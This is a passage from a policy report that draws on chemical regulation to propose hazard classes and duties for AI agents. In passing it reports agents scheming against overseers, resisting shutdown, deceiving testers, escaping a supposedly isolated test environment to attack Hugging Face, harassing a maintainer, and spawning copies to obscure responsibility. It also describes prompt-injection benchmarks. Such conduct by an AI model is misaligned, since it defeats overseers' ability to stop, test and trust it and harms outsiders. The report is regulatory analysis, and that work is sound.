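REACH puts the burden of proof on companies. Under Article 5 ("no data, no market"), a company may not make or sell a substance covered by the registration rules until the substance has been registered with the required information. Before REACH, European authorities had to show that an existing chemical was dangerous before they could restrict it, and tens of thousands of chemicals stayed on sale with little testing.

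The rule has worked less well than its name suggests. ECHA issues a registration number after checking that a dossier is complete, which takes much less time than checking whether its studies are adequate. In 2018, about three-quarters of ECHA's detailed compliance checks found important safety information missing. ECHA selects dossiers that look problematic for these checks, so the share across all dossiers is probably lower. The EU later raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. But when ECHA finds a gap, the company often gets years to run the missing test and usually keeps selling the substance in the meantime.

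A company in this position has little reason to hurry, because an unfavourable result could reduce its sales and it loses almost nothing while the result is missing. American pesticide law is stricter. As the U.S. Supreme Court explains, the EPA can demand more data on a registered pesticide and suspend the registration if the manufacturer doesn't take appropriate steps to provide it.

For agents, a completed form would be even weaker evidence than a chemical dossier, since an operator could write "stops on command" without ever testing it. Inspectors should check a random sample of entries as well as the suspicious ones, because only a random sample can show what share of all entries in the register are wrong.

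### What counts as evidence about an agent

Developers and operators hold most of the evidence about agents, as chemical companies do about their products. For example, the false tip to the Philadelphia police became known because Anthropic searched its own logs. A regulator could adopt EFSA's rule and require companies to register each test before running it, so that a company that ran ten stop drills could not submit only the two that went well.

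Chemicals are easier to test than AI agents in one respect, because a molecule doesn't behave differently in a laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison to agents. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution until the test ended. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU added road tests to its approval rules in 2017. An agent can deceive testers without anyone programming it to, which is why Cohen distrusted safety tests.

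Existing safety tests also rarely resemble real use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks and found that 34 ran in simplified simulated environments and only one ran live. Small changes to the set-up can greatly change the results. In one study the paper describes, removing a single tool cut the rate at which agents schemed against their overseers from 59% to 3%. In another, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of trials, which is a good reason to run a stop drill on any deployment that uses it.

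Li and colleagues then ran twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed. AgentHarm measures how fully a model carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. The table gives scores for five of the models, with higher scores meaning less safe behaviour.

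| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Across the eleven models with complete results, the study found no evidence that the benchmarks' safety rankings agreed. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94.

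This is less damning than it sounds. The benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, and we wouldn't expect a list of flammable chemicals to match a list of poisonous ones. Ten of the twelve models also scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them. With only eleven models, the study could also have missed a modest amount of agreement.

The disagreement between the two prompt-injection benchmarks is more troubling because they are supposed to measure the same hazard. As with D5, the choice of test can decide the classification. A regulator using InjecAgent would find nothing wrong with GPT-5.4, even though every attack in AgentDojo succeeded. AgentDojo's results were fairly consistent across four of its five simulated workplaces, so random noise is an unlikely explanation.

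A statute should name a test method for each property and should never let one general "safety score" decide an agent's class. Li and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state how much authority the agent had and how realistic the environment was, and report how results vary between runs. A regulator could refuse results that omit this information. For the four properties here, direct evidence such as bank statements, permission settings and drill results should outweigh any benchmark.

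### Choosing the classifier

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
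| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of many stakeholders should set them | +1.08 |
| Companies should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | +0.79 |
| State bodies should check | +0.89 |
| Accredited third parties should check | +1.28 |

Respondents also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (+1.44). The experts objected less to companies checking their own systems than to companies writing the rules. Under chemical law, suppliers similarly classify their own products but don't choose the cut-offs.

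The survey is two years old and covered advanced AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about hazard classes for agents. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

Once a panel has set the cut-offs, someone has to apply them to each deployment. The candidates are the principal, an independent evaluator, and a public authority that keeps a binding list.

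| | Self-classification | Independent evaluator | Binding public list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | hours | probably days or weeks | often years |
| Cost | staff time | a fee for each assessment | high for each entry, but every user shares the result |
| How industry could capture it | the company picks favourable tests | the evaluator wants repeat business | companies lobby, sue and supply most of the data |

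Self-classification is the only method fast enough to keep up with every change in an agent's permissions. It is also the easiest to manipulate, though a public register and random checks would help limit this.

An independent evaluator has expertise that a business such as a plumbing company lacks, but may still be tempted to favor the clients that pay it. In the 1970s American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large contract laboratory, had falsified safety studies that manufacturers submitted to regulators. A regulator could reduce this temptation by assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund.

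With a binding list, everyone uses the same classification, and one careful decision can cover thousands of users. But the dispute over titanium dioxide's classification lasted nine years, and most agent deployments will change within about two months. A list would suit a popular agent in a vendor's standard set-up if the authority could revise the entry quickly when the vendor changed the product.

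Most deployments should probably start with self-classification. If an agent has powers that could put it in the worst category, such as renting servers without approval, an accredited evaluator could confirm any claim that the agent is unclassified. The authority could reserve its list for widely used set-ups and cases where companies or evaluators disagree.

### A default for missing data

Whoever classifies agents will often lack the evidence to decide, as the German assessors did for most of the REACH structures they checked. A statute therefore needs a default, and a draft might read:

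1. Before launch, the principal must hold valid evidence on each of the four properties. A test counts only if the principal registered it beforehand and reported every result.
2. If evidence on a property is missing, the principal must treat the deployment as being in the mildest category of that class. If the deployment has powers that could put it in the most severe category, the principal must use that category.
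3. The register must mark such a classification "provisional: no data".
4. If evidence is still missing after 90 days, the most severe category applies. The clock stops only for delays that the authority or an assigned evaluator causes.
5. The authority may suspend sales of a model or agent whose supplier withholds evidence that principals need.

Under this rule, a plumbing company that launches its invoicing agent on an ordinary cloud account without running a stop drill would start in category 2 for persistence. It could leave the class the same day by registering and passing a drill. If the company moved the agent to hosts that nobody can shut down, the default would be category 1. The 90 days are a placeholder. The fourth point draws on the glyphosate extension ruling and is meant to keep companies from gaining time by submitting an incomplete file.

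The default will sometimes label harmless agents as hazardous because of missing paperwork, and if most entries stayed provisional, people would soon learn to ignore them. The "no data" mark at least lets readers distinguish an untested agent from one that kept running after a stop order. For persistence and publishing, a drill or a check of the agent's permissions should resolve a provisional entry quickly.

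Whether an agent acts unattended is harder to establish, because the evidence may include a test of whether supervisors catch planted errors, and a two-person firm may have nobody to run that test. For standard set-ups, the vendor could supply the planted errors and score the results automatically. A firm with an unusual set-up would have to pay an evaluator or accept the provisional category.

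## Classifying families of agents and preventing evasion

An evaluator who needs a week for each unusual deployment will fall behind if operators launch a hundred a day. Chemical regulators have a similar problem with per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), synthetic chemicals used since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. People call them "forever chemicals" because they break down extremely slowly. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) puts their number at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400.

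Toxicologists have studied a few PFAS closely but know little or nothing about the hazards of most. *Assembly and Curation of Lists of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (Williams, Gaines and colleagues, 2022) describes testing thousands of them by traditional methods as impractical, partly because of the number of animals required. Regulators have therefore moved towards defining the whole group by chemical structure, which a computer can check without any tests.

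### Two definitions of PFAS

*Reconciling Terminology of the Universe of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*, published by the OECD in July 2021, defines PFAS broadly. With a few exceptions, a PFAS is any substance with at least one fully fluorinated methyl (–CF3) or methylene (–CF2–) carbon atom that has no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached to it. A month earlier, the American EPA had proposed a narrower definition for a reporting rule. That definition requires a –CF2– group next to another carbon that carries fluorine. Both carbons must have only single bonds, and neither may carry hydrogen.

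Williams and colleagues applied both definitions to an EPA database of 906,511 chemicals. The OECD definition covered 38,382 of them and the EPA definition covered 9,389, about a quarter as many.

The EPA's definition leaves out some chemicals that most experts would call PFAS. It includes perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), one of the best-known PFAS, but excludes a highly branched molecule made of the same atoms, because no two of that molecule's fluorinated carbons are side by side. Wolf (2025) warned Vermont's legislators that a definition narrower than the OECD's would let companies design new molecules that do the same damage but aren't covered by the law.

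The OECD's definition has the opposite problem, since it covers many medicines in which the fluorinated part is a tiny fraction of the molecule. Schymanski, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) in PubChem*, found that it covers more than 7 million of the 116 million compounds in PubChem, an open database. PubChem includes compounds that nobody has made, so far fewer matter to a regulator.

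A group defined by structure can also exclude a substance that regulators later consider hazardous. In November 2021 the EPA dropped trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) from its main list of PFAS structures because officials considered the molecule too short. In June 2026 ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, according to Terra Daily's *EU agency says 'forever chemical' TFA toxic for human reproduction*. Drafters who define a group by structure therefore still need hazard criteria for substances outside it.

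### The dispute over terminology and the EU restriction

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets standard names for chemicals, has a project on PFAS terminology. In June 2025, twenty scientists objected in *Scientists' Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs* (Sigmund, Venier et al., 2025) that some people wanted to use IUPAC's authority to narrow the definition for political or economic reasons. They feared that a new version might exclude TFA, fluorinated gases or polymers. Five of the twenty had served as paid expert witnesses, which may be relevant because the statement questions other people's motives.

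Their best argument is that the definition of a group and the scope of a law are separate questions. A government can exempt a polymer openly, and give its reasons, without denying that it is a PFAS. Canada's current action on PFAS, for example, excludes fluoropolymers. A drafter could do the same with agents. A hospital's backup system may deserve an exemption from some duties, but the register should still record that it is persistent.

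The EU may soon restrict PFAS as a group. Five national authorities announced the plan in July 2021, and CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* says it would cover around 14,000 chemicals. The Risk Assessment Committee adopted its opinion in March 2026. ECHA's Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) followed on 19 November, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. SEAC supports a ban with exemptions, which its chair explained in AIHA (2026) are for uses where an immediate ban would do more harm than good.

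The restriction is not yet law. According to ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026), the Commission must still propose it and member states must vote. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for legislation. Defining a group avoids thousands of toxicity tests but not arguments about individual uses. Slides from ECHA (2026) list eight sectors, including military equipment and printing, that the committees considered but did not evaluate in detail.

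PFAS regulation makes the contrast between chemical law and AI law less simple. When testing is too slow, chemical regulators classify substances by structure, much as AI laws use training compute as a proxy for capability. Williams and colleagues accept that structure is only a proxy for "PFAS-like behavior", and that some PFAS have more in common with chemicals outside the group. But structure is a better proxy for persistence than compute is for danger, because strong carbon–fluorine bonds are the reason PFAS last so long, and advances elsewhere in chemistry won't change that.

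### Bisphenol A and its replacement

Regulators also define groups of substances because companies can replace a restricted substance with a chemically similar one. Chemists call this regrettable substitution when the replacement turns out to have similar hazards.

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make hard plastics and the resins that line food cans, and it helps print appear on till receipts. It can also act like the hormone oestrogen. The EU banned it from baby bottles in 2011, and from January 2020 limited it in receipt paper to less than 0.02% by weight. Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), which differs from BPA only in the short bridge that joins the molecule's two phenol rings. In January 2023 the EU put BPS on its list of substances of very high concern because it can harm reproduction and disrupt hormones, two of the reasons the EU had already given for listing BPA.

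The Commission's later rule on food packaging, adopted in December 2024, is harder to evade. It bans most uses of BPA in materials that touch food. It also covers other bisphenols officially classified in the most serious categories for cancer, genetic damage, reproductive harm or hormone disruption. Because the rule requires evidence of hazard as well as membership in a structural group, it doesn't ban a bisphenol merely for its structure. Its weakness is that a new bisphenol can stay in use until officials classify it.

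Substitution would be much faster with agents. If a regulator listed one open-source agent by name, somebody could copy the code, change the name and release it the same afternoon. A rule that covered any agent with the same powers to copy itself and rent servers would apply to the new version immediately.

### Grouping and read-across

Under REACH, a company can treat substances as a group if their structures suggest their properties will be similar or follow a regular pattern. It can then use test results for one substance to predict a property of another, which is called read-across. The company has to justify the prediction, and structural similarity alone is usually not enough.

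Hexane shows how read-across can fail. Pentane, hexane and heptane are chains of five, six and seven carbon atoms, and all three catch fire easily, so a chemist could predict hexane's flammability from the other two. But long exposure to hexane can damage the nerves in people's hands and feet, because the body turns it into 2,5-hexanedione. The body makes little or none of this chemical from pentane or heptane, so someone who relied on tests of those two would miss hexane's worst effect.

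The EPA has tried a compromise between testing each of the 10,000 PFAS and assuming that they all behave alike. *Development of chemical categories for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS)* sorts them into structural categories to help choose candidates for testing, which requires far fewer tests.

To group agents in the same way, a regulator would need a structural feature that explains the hazard, as the carbon–fluorine bond explains chemical persistence. Grouping agents by model family would often be wrong, because an agent's persistence depends heavily on its host. A better structural rule would cover any deployment that its host cannot remove and whose keys no person can read. An inspector could put such a deployment in category 1 for persistence based on its design documents, without waiting for a stop drill.

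Read-across could also save work when a vendor updates its product. Suppose an invoicing agent passed a stop drill because the office manager could delete its cloud account. The same result should hold for a new model on the same account, provided the agent can't start copies elsewhere. Extending the result to a version with a new tool would be unsafe, as with the bridging principles for mixtures.

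### When a change requires a new classification

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans, the harness is the software that runs the model in a loop and turns its output into actions, and the scaffold gives the model tools and memory. The harness may also contain the points where a person must give approval, so an operator can make an agent much more hazardous by editing the harness without changing the model or tools.

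A regulator needs to know whether the old classification is still reliable, not whether the result is a new agent. The classification's reliability depends on the property in question.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model | persistence, if the agent has the power to start copies; acting unattended, if the model decides when to ask a person |
| New prompt | publishing and acting unattended, if the prompt affects when the agent asks a person |
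| New tool | whatever the tool makes possible, such as self-funding for a payment card |
| New host | persistence, and self-funding if running costs change |
| Approval step removed | publishing and acting unattended |

A statute could define a change as "material" if it might move the deployment into a different category. Operators would need a more definite rule, such as one that counts any new power to spend money, send messages, rent servers or start copies of the agent as material, but not the correction of a spelling mistake in a prompt.

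Chemical law has a numerical version of this test. If a mixture is already classified as hazardous and one of its hazardous ingredients makes up 10% of it, CLP lets the supplier vary that ingredient between 8% and 12% without a new evaluation. Similarly, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on AI models generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Giving an agent a payment card takes no training compute, so the Commission's test can't detect the changes that matter most here.

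Small changes can also add up. An operator who raises an agent's daily spending limit of $100 by 10% every week will have a limit of about $14,200 after a year, though no single increase looks significant. The law should therefore compare each version of an agent with the last assessed version. This would also help with agents that can edit their own instructions, as the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer could.

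### Whether a thousand copies are one agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030, in which a homeowner lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults agents based on GPT-7 and uses a group of small Qwen models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the Claude agent that approved the connection. The eighteen Claudes might count as one agent because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory.

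Arbel and colleagues separate the problem of connecting each action to a human principal ("thin" identity) from that of dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one ("thick" identity). They argue that thin identity is not enough, because a principal may be bankrupt, abroad or unable to predict what an agent will do.

One proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued in its own name, and each of its official actions would need a digital certificate. The AI managers are expected to guard the certificate, since handing it to a system with different goals could cost the corporation its money. Badly organised A-corps would eventually run out of funds, leaving those with coherent goals. This argument is theoretical and depends on the managers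 responding to financial losses much as companies do.

A hazard classification can work with thin identity because its duties fall on principals. It would be harder to reconcile with A-corps, because a corporation whose AI managers can pay its server bills without asking anyone is what a self-funding class is meant to identify. The certificates would make the corporation's actions easier to trace, but people would still need a way to stop its payments.

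For classification, how copies are counted depends on who runs them. If one company runs a thousand copies from the same account, they are one deployment. The stop drill described earlier already counts them together, and message limits should too. Otherwise each copy could message 20 people a day without approval, just below the illustrative cut-off for category 2, while together they reached 20,000, which is 20 times the cut-off for category 1. Supervision also needs to be assessed across all the copies, because one employee watching a thousand of them over an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each.

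If a thousand customers each run one copy of a vendor's product, that counts as a thousand deployments, because each customer chooses its own permissions and supervisor. Customers who keep the standard set-up can still use the vendor's test results.

### Splitting a self-funding agent

Cut-offs give operators a reason to split one agent into several. Suppose an agent earns $200 a week, costs $168 a week to run and has $2,000 in its wallet. It covers its own costs and pays its bills without approval, so the illustrative 90-day test classifies it as self-funding. The operator then replaces it with two agents, a "seller" that does the work but can't spend anything and a "buyer" that pays the bills for both. All the seller's income goes to the operator's company, which automatically passes it to the buyer and records it as a subsidy.

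| | Weekly income | Weekly bills it pays | Wallet | How long it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | $200 | $168 | $2,000 | no predictable end |
| Seller | $200, all passed on | $0 | $0 | it can't pay for anything |
| Buyer | $0 on paper | $168 | $2,000 | 83 days |
| Seller and buyer together | $200 | $168 | $2,000 | no predictable end |

The 90-day test ignores subsidies, so each agent falls outside the class, although together they do what the original did. An operator may not have to plan such a split. Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents themselves to obscure who is involved in harmful actions by creating more agents, much as people set up subsidiaries of subsidiaries. They point out that starting another copy of a model is far easier than creating a company.

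### Three remedies and whom they wrongly include

| Remedy | Does it catch the split? | Whom it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Group by model family | only if both agents use the same family | other customers who use the model |
| Aggregate by principal | yes, if inspectors can identify the principal | large companies with many unrelated agents |
| Reclassify on material change | only if the new assessment covers both agents together | operators who make routine updates |

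Grouping by model family would classify every deployment of a model once some of them proved self-funding. If 100,000 deployments used the model and 200 funded themselves, the rule would wrongly classify 499 deployments for every one it classified correctly. The operator could also evade the rule by using a different company's model for the buyer. Defining a family raises the same difficulty as defining PFAS. A little extra training would evade a definition limited to identical copies, while a definition that includes every descendant would cover small models that have inherited almost nothing relevant. Family grouping is more defensible for hazards that come from the model itself, such as a strong tendency to resist shutdown, but an operator should still be able to rebut the classification with a drill.

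Aggregating by principal means adding up the income, costs and balances of all the agents that one person or company controls. American banks must similarly add together the cash transactions that one person makes in a day and report them if the total exceeds $10,000. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is weaker because it counts tonnage separately for each legal entity. Two sister companies can therefore each import 0.9 tonnes of a substance without registering it, although a single company importing 1.8 tonnes would have to.

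Adding up everything a company's agents do can put the company in a class because of its size alone. A bank with 500 unrelated agents, each messaging three outsiders a day without approval, would reach 1,500 people and enter category 1 for publishing. A narrower rule would combine only agents that share money or passwords, or can start one another. The seller and buyer would still count together because they share money, but the bank's agents would count separately if they had separate accounts and access.

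Rules of this kind fail if the inspector can't find the principal or if the agents belong to independent principals. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents can acquire abilities that no single agent has and no principal approved. Adding up one company's agents would miss a hazard that appears only when they trade with another company's agents.

Reclassifying on material change would force the operator to report the split, because moving the wallet to a new agent is a material change. But if the evaluator then assessed the seller and buyer separately, both would pass again. An operator who launched two agents from the start would have no change to report. The rule could also create a lot of paperwork. A company that updates the models in its 30 deployments every month would face 360 assessments a year if every update counted as a material change, which is a good reason to retest only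 the properties that an update could affect.

A workable statute would probably group linked agents under one principal and reassess them after a material change. Operators have the records, so they should have to show that agents with shared money or passwords are really separate. Some ordinary businesses would still fall into a regulated class because of how they arrange their accounts, and the regulator could exempt them for a fixed period, as SEAC proposes for some uses of PFAS. ECOticias warns that authorities must not let such periods become indefinite postponements, so an exemption for agents should expire unless the operator reapplies with current evidence.

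## Attaching duties to a classification

An exemption is only worth applying for if the class carries a duty. In chemical law the usual duty is a label, and few people object to labelling a substance for its hazard alone. The long-running dispute is over laws that ban a substance because of its hazard class, regardless of how much of it anyone will encounter.

### Bans based on hazard and bans based on risk

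Under the "cut-off criteria" in the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation, regulators generally can't approve an active ingredient that belongs in category 1A or 1B for cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, that disrupts hormones, or that is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT). A manufacturer can sometimes get a carcinogen approved by showing that exposure is negligible, for example because the product stays in a closed system. There is no such exception for mutagens or PBT substances.

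The EU uses a "generic risk approach" for many consumer products. For example, shops generally can't sell the public a category 1A or 1B carcinogen, or a mixture that contains enough of one. Lawmakers have assumed that widely sold products reach people, so nobody estimates the exposure from each glue or paint.

The American Toxic Substances Control Act covers most industrial chemicals. Since a 2016 reform, the EPA has had to decide whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" when people make, use or dispose of it. If so, the agency must restrict it enough to remove that risk. The law allows at most three and a half years for each evaluation. Asbestos, which doctors had linked to lung disease about a century earlier, was among the first ten chemicals the EPA chose to evaluate, in December 2016. The agency finished evaluating the main commercial type four years later and banned it in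 March 2024.

Marx-Stoelting, Ritz and colleagues (2026) argue against cut-offs in *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards*, a paper from a symposium at the BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute. They point out that two chemicals with a similar hazard can differ in potency by many orders of magnitude, so a ban on the whole class treats the weak one like the strong one. Their best example is ethanol. If the EU put it in one of the worst classes, the biocides law would ban it as a disinfectant, but people could still drink it. The law allows exceptions where a ban would do society disproportionate harm, so hospitals would probably keep their hand gel, but someone would have to argue for the exception.

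Hazard-based bans are also open to favouritism. *Risk versus Hazard* (Löfstedt, 2011) drew on 45 interviews with regulators, policymakers and industry representatives and found no clear consensus on when to regulate by hazard and when by risk. Britain leaned more towards risk than Sweden did, and agencies within the same country disagreed. *The codification of hazard* summarises Löfstedt's critique: countries use hazard to ban chemicals that don't matter to their economies and risk to keep the ones that do. A government could easily do the same with AI agents by banning a foreign platform for its hazardous properties and asking for a risk assessment of the domestic one. Fixing the duties for each class before anyone knows whose agents will fall into it would make this harder.

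Defenders of hazard-based rules reply that risk assessments are slow and rest on numbers that keep changing. *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), a briefing from the Swedish campaign group ChemSec, describes how EFSA set a safe daily dose for bisphenol A in 2006, cut it about tenfold in 2015 and by another factor of 20,000 in 2023. The BfR disagreed with the last cut and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. *Conducting evaluations of evidence* (Chartres, Sass and colleagues, 2022) compares four official assessments of the chemical PFOA from 2016 to 2018, whose limits for blood serum ranged from 2 to 89 nanograms per millilitre.

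Both examples are disputes about the safe dose, so they don't prove that exposure is just as hard to estimate. But ChemSec is probably right that nobody knows where all the hazardous chemicals are in use, and without that knowledge an exposure estimate is partly guesswork. Herzler and colleagues (2021), in *The “EU chemicals strategy for sustainability” questions regulatory toxicology*, concede that regulating without in-depth assessment would be much faster, but object that it would also be unscientific and arbitrary. Speed matters more for agents, because most deployments would change many times before an evaluation on the American timetable was finished.

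### What counts as exposure for an agent

Toxicologists define exposure as how much of something reaches a target, how often, and for how long. For an agent, the targets are the people and computer systems it affects, while its host, tools and permissions count as part of the hazard.

Suppose a plumbing company and a debt collector use the same invoicing agent, and both let it message up to 20,000 people a day without approval. Both deployments are in the illustrative category 1 for publishing. The plumber's agent writes to each of its 40 customers twice a month, or 960 messages a year. The debt collector has 200,000 debtors, so at the same rate its agent sends 4.8 million. A purely hazard-based law would give both companies the same heavy duties, which would be odd.

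However, exposure estimates for agents can be completely wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents in an environment it believed was isolated, so an honest estimate of the number of outsiders exposed would have been zero. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate it.

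An estimate also no longer applies when the use changes. *A framework for chemical safety assessment incorporating new approach methodologies within REACH* notes that a chemical approved for short-term use may need a new assessment if someone wants to use it for longer. Agents would routinely need reassessment for this reason, while chemicals need it only occasionally.

A sensible compromise would be to base light duties on hazard alone and reduce heavier ones when exposure is low, provided the operator uses software to keep it low. For example, a plumber who uses an agent could cap it at ten messages a day. Nobody can enforce a cap on an agent that can't be stopped, so the law should assume exposure in that case, as the EU does for consumer products.

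### A ladder of duties

The triggers below are illustrations and use the categories suggested earlier.

| Duty | What it involves | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | a register entry, and telling people that they are dealing with an agent | any of the four properties |
| Named principal | the host or bank verifies who is legally answerable | publishing in category 1 |
| Tested stop procedure | a stop drill every year | acting unattended in category 1, or persistence in category 2 |
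| Insurance or a bond | money for people the agent harms | self-funding, or publishing and acting unattended, both in category 1 |
| Prior authorisation | an official approves the deployment and can cap its balance | persistence in category 1 |
| Prohibition | nobody may launch it, and hosts must refuse it | persistence in category 1 with self-funding |

The duties accumulate, so a self-funding agent also needs a verified principal and a yearly drill. The one exception is a deployment in category 1 for persistence, because it has already failed its drill or has a design that prevents anyone from shutting it down. A company that is in category 1 only because of a forgotten copy can leave by finding the copy and passing a new drill.

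An agent that publishes needs a named principal so that people have someone to complain to. Scott Shambaugh had no one when an agent attacked him online. If an agent acts unattended, its operator needs to practice stopping it, because a mistake may be hours old before anyone notices. A self-funding agent can usually afford insurance premiums. Requiring insurance from a hobbyist whose agent writes a blog would revive the free-speech objection, but a legislature could limit the requirement to commercial operators.

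An agent that is both persistent and self-funding warrants stricter duties than one with either property alone, because each property removes a different limit on the damage. Suppose an agent does $50 of damage a day and nobody notices for 72 days. If it funds itself but stops when ordered to, it does $3,600 of damage. If it ignores the order but has only $2,000 to spend and costs $168 a week to run, it shuts down after 83 days, having done $4,150 of damage. If it ignores the order and covers its costs, the damage reaches $91,250 after five years and keeps growing. It may also spend any surplus on copies of itself. For a similar reason, chemical law treats a persistent substance more severely if it also accumulates.

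### Senator Warner's register and Werbach's bond

None of the main proposals for putting duties on agents is law yet. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described it soon afterwards as pending in the Senate's commerce committee.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill mainly about competition, would let people send an agent of their choice to shop, post or change settings for them on very large platforms. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In the June text published by Senator Mark Warner's office, a platform is very large if it has more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, with an evaluation within 180 days. An agent would have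 to keep real-time records of its actions, and it would not be allowed to benefit itself at the user's expense or hand its authority to another company's AI without the user's express permission. No contract could waive these duties, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

This covers disclosure and, according to CyberScoop, a link between each agent and its human operator's identity. Users can also withdraw an agent's permission, but this is a weak off switch because it would cut the agent off from the platform and leave it running everywhere else.

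The bill's duties depend on whether an agent accesses a big platform, not on whether it has hazardous properties. A shopping agent that asks before every purchase would need a registered provider, but an agent that sells translations through its own website and pays its own server bill would not. An agent without a user could not take the official route, because the June text covers only agents that a user has expressly authorised.

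Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology exists to enforce such duties, because nobody can yet produce a reliable record of what an agent did and why. Recording why is the hard part, but the June text requires only records of actions, which ordinary software can log. Goodman's worry about the FTC is harder to answer. The Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners, so a register of approved agents might become a political tool.

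The bill also doesn't specify who pays when an agent causes a loss. A registered agent asked for a good hotel in New York might book a far more expensive room than the customer expected. Davis Wright Tremaine finds nothing in the bill that divides that loss between the customer, the hotel, the platform and the provider.

The law article *Agents, Inc* (Werbach 2026) proposes a register of AI agents with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with protections meant to encourage voluntary registration. Full registration requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the agent causes a loss. A program on a blockchain would hold the bond. Werbach expects the records to give insurers the information they need to price cover for agents, so that the system could sustain itself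 without a government mandate.

The first and third tiers fit the ladder well, but a voluntary scheme will mostly attract people who are already careful. MJ Rathbun's operator, who stayed anonymous, would have had little reason to join. The bond also works best when there is a principal, because a surety normally recovers its money from the person it vouched for. Without a principal, the surety will probably demand the whole sum in advance.

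### Delaware's company for agents

Delaware, where a large share of American companies are incorporated, has drafted a law for companies run by AI agents (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). An artificial intelligence company (AIC) could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and would have to keep a log of its activities. Its single owner, called a member, would have to keep it adequately capitalised, and would be liable for its debts only after failing to do so or using it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law.

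AICs would exist only in a supervised trial that ends after 30 months. A committee of officials and outside experts would admit each one, and officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. Each AIC would have to tell the people it deals with that it is a test entity and explain how to complain. It could not run a bank. Spotlight Delaware expects the bill to reach the state legislature in 2027. In August, Argentina's Congress was already considering a bill on companies run by agents.

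On the ladder, this is prior authorisation plus a capital requirement, which is about right for an agent that funds itself. But if a court dissolved the company, the agent could keep running on the same servers with any money the court hadn't found, so a stop drill should be a condition of entry.

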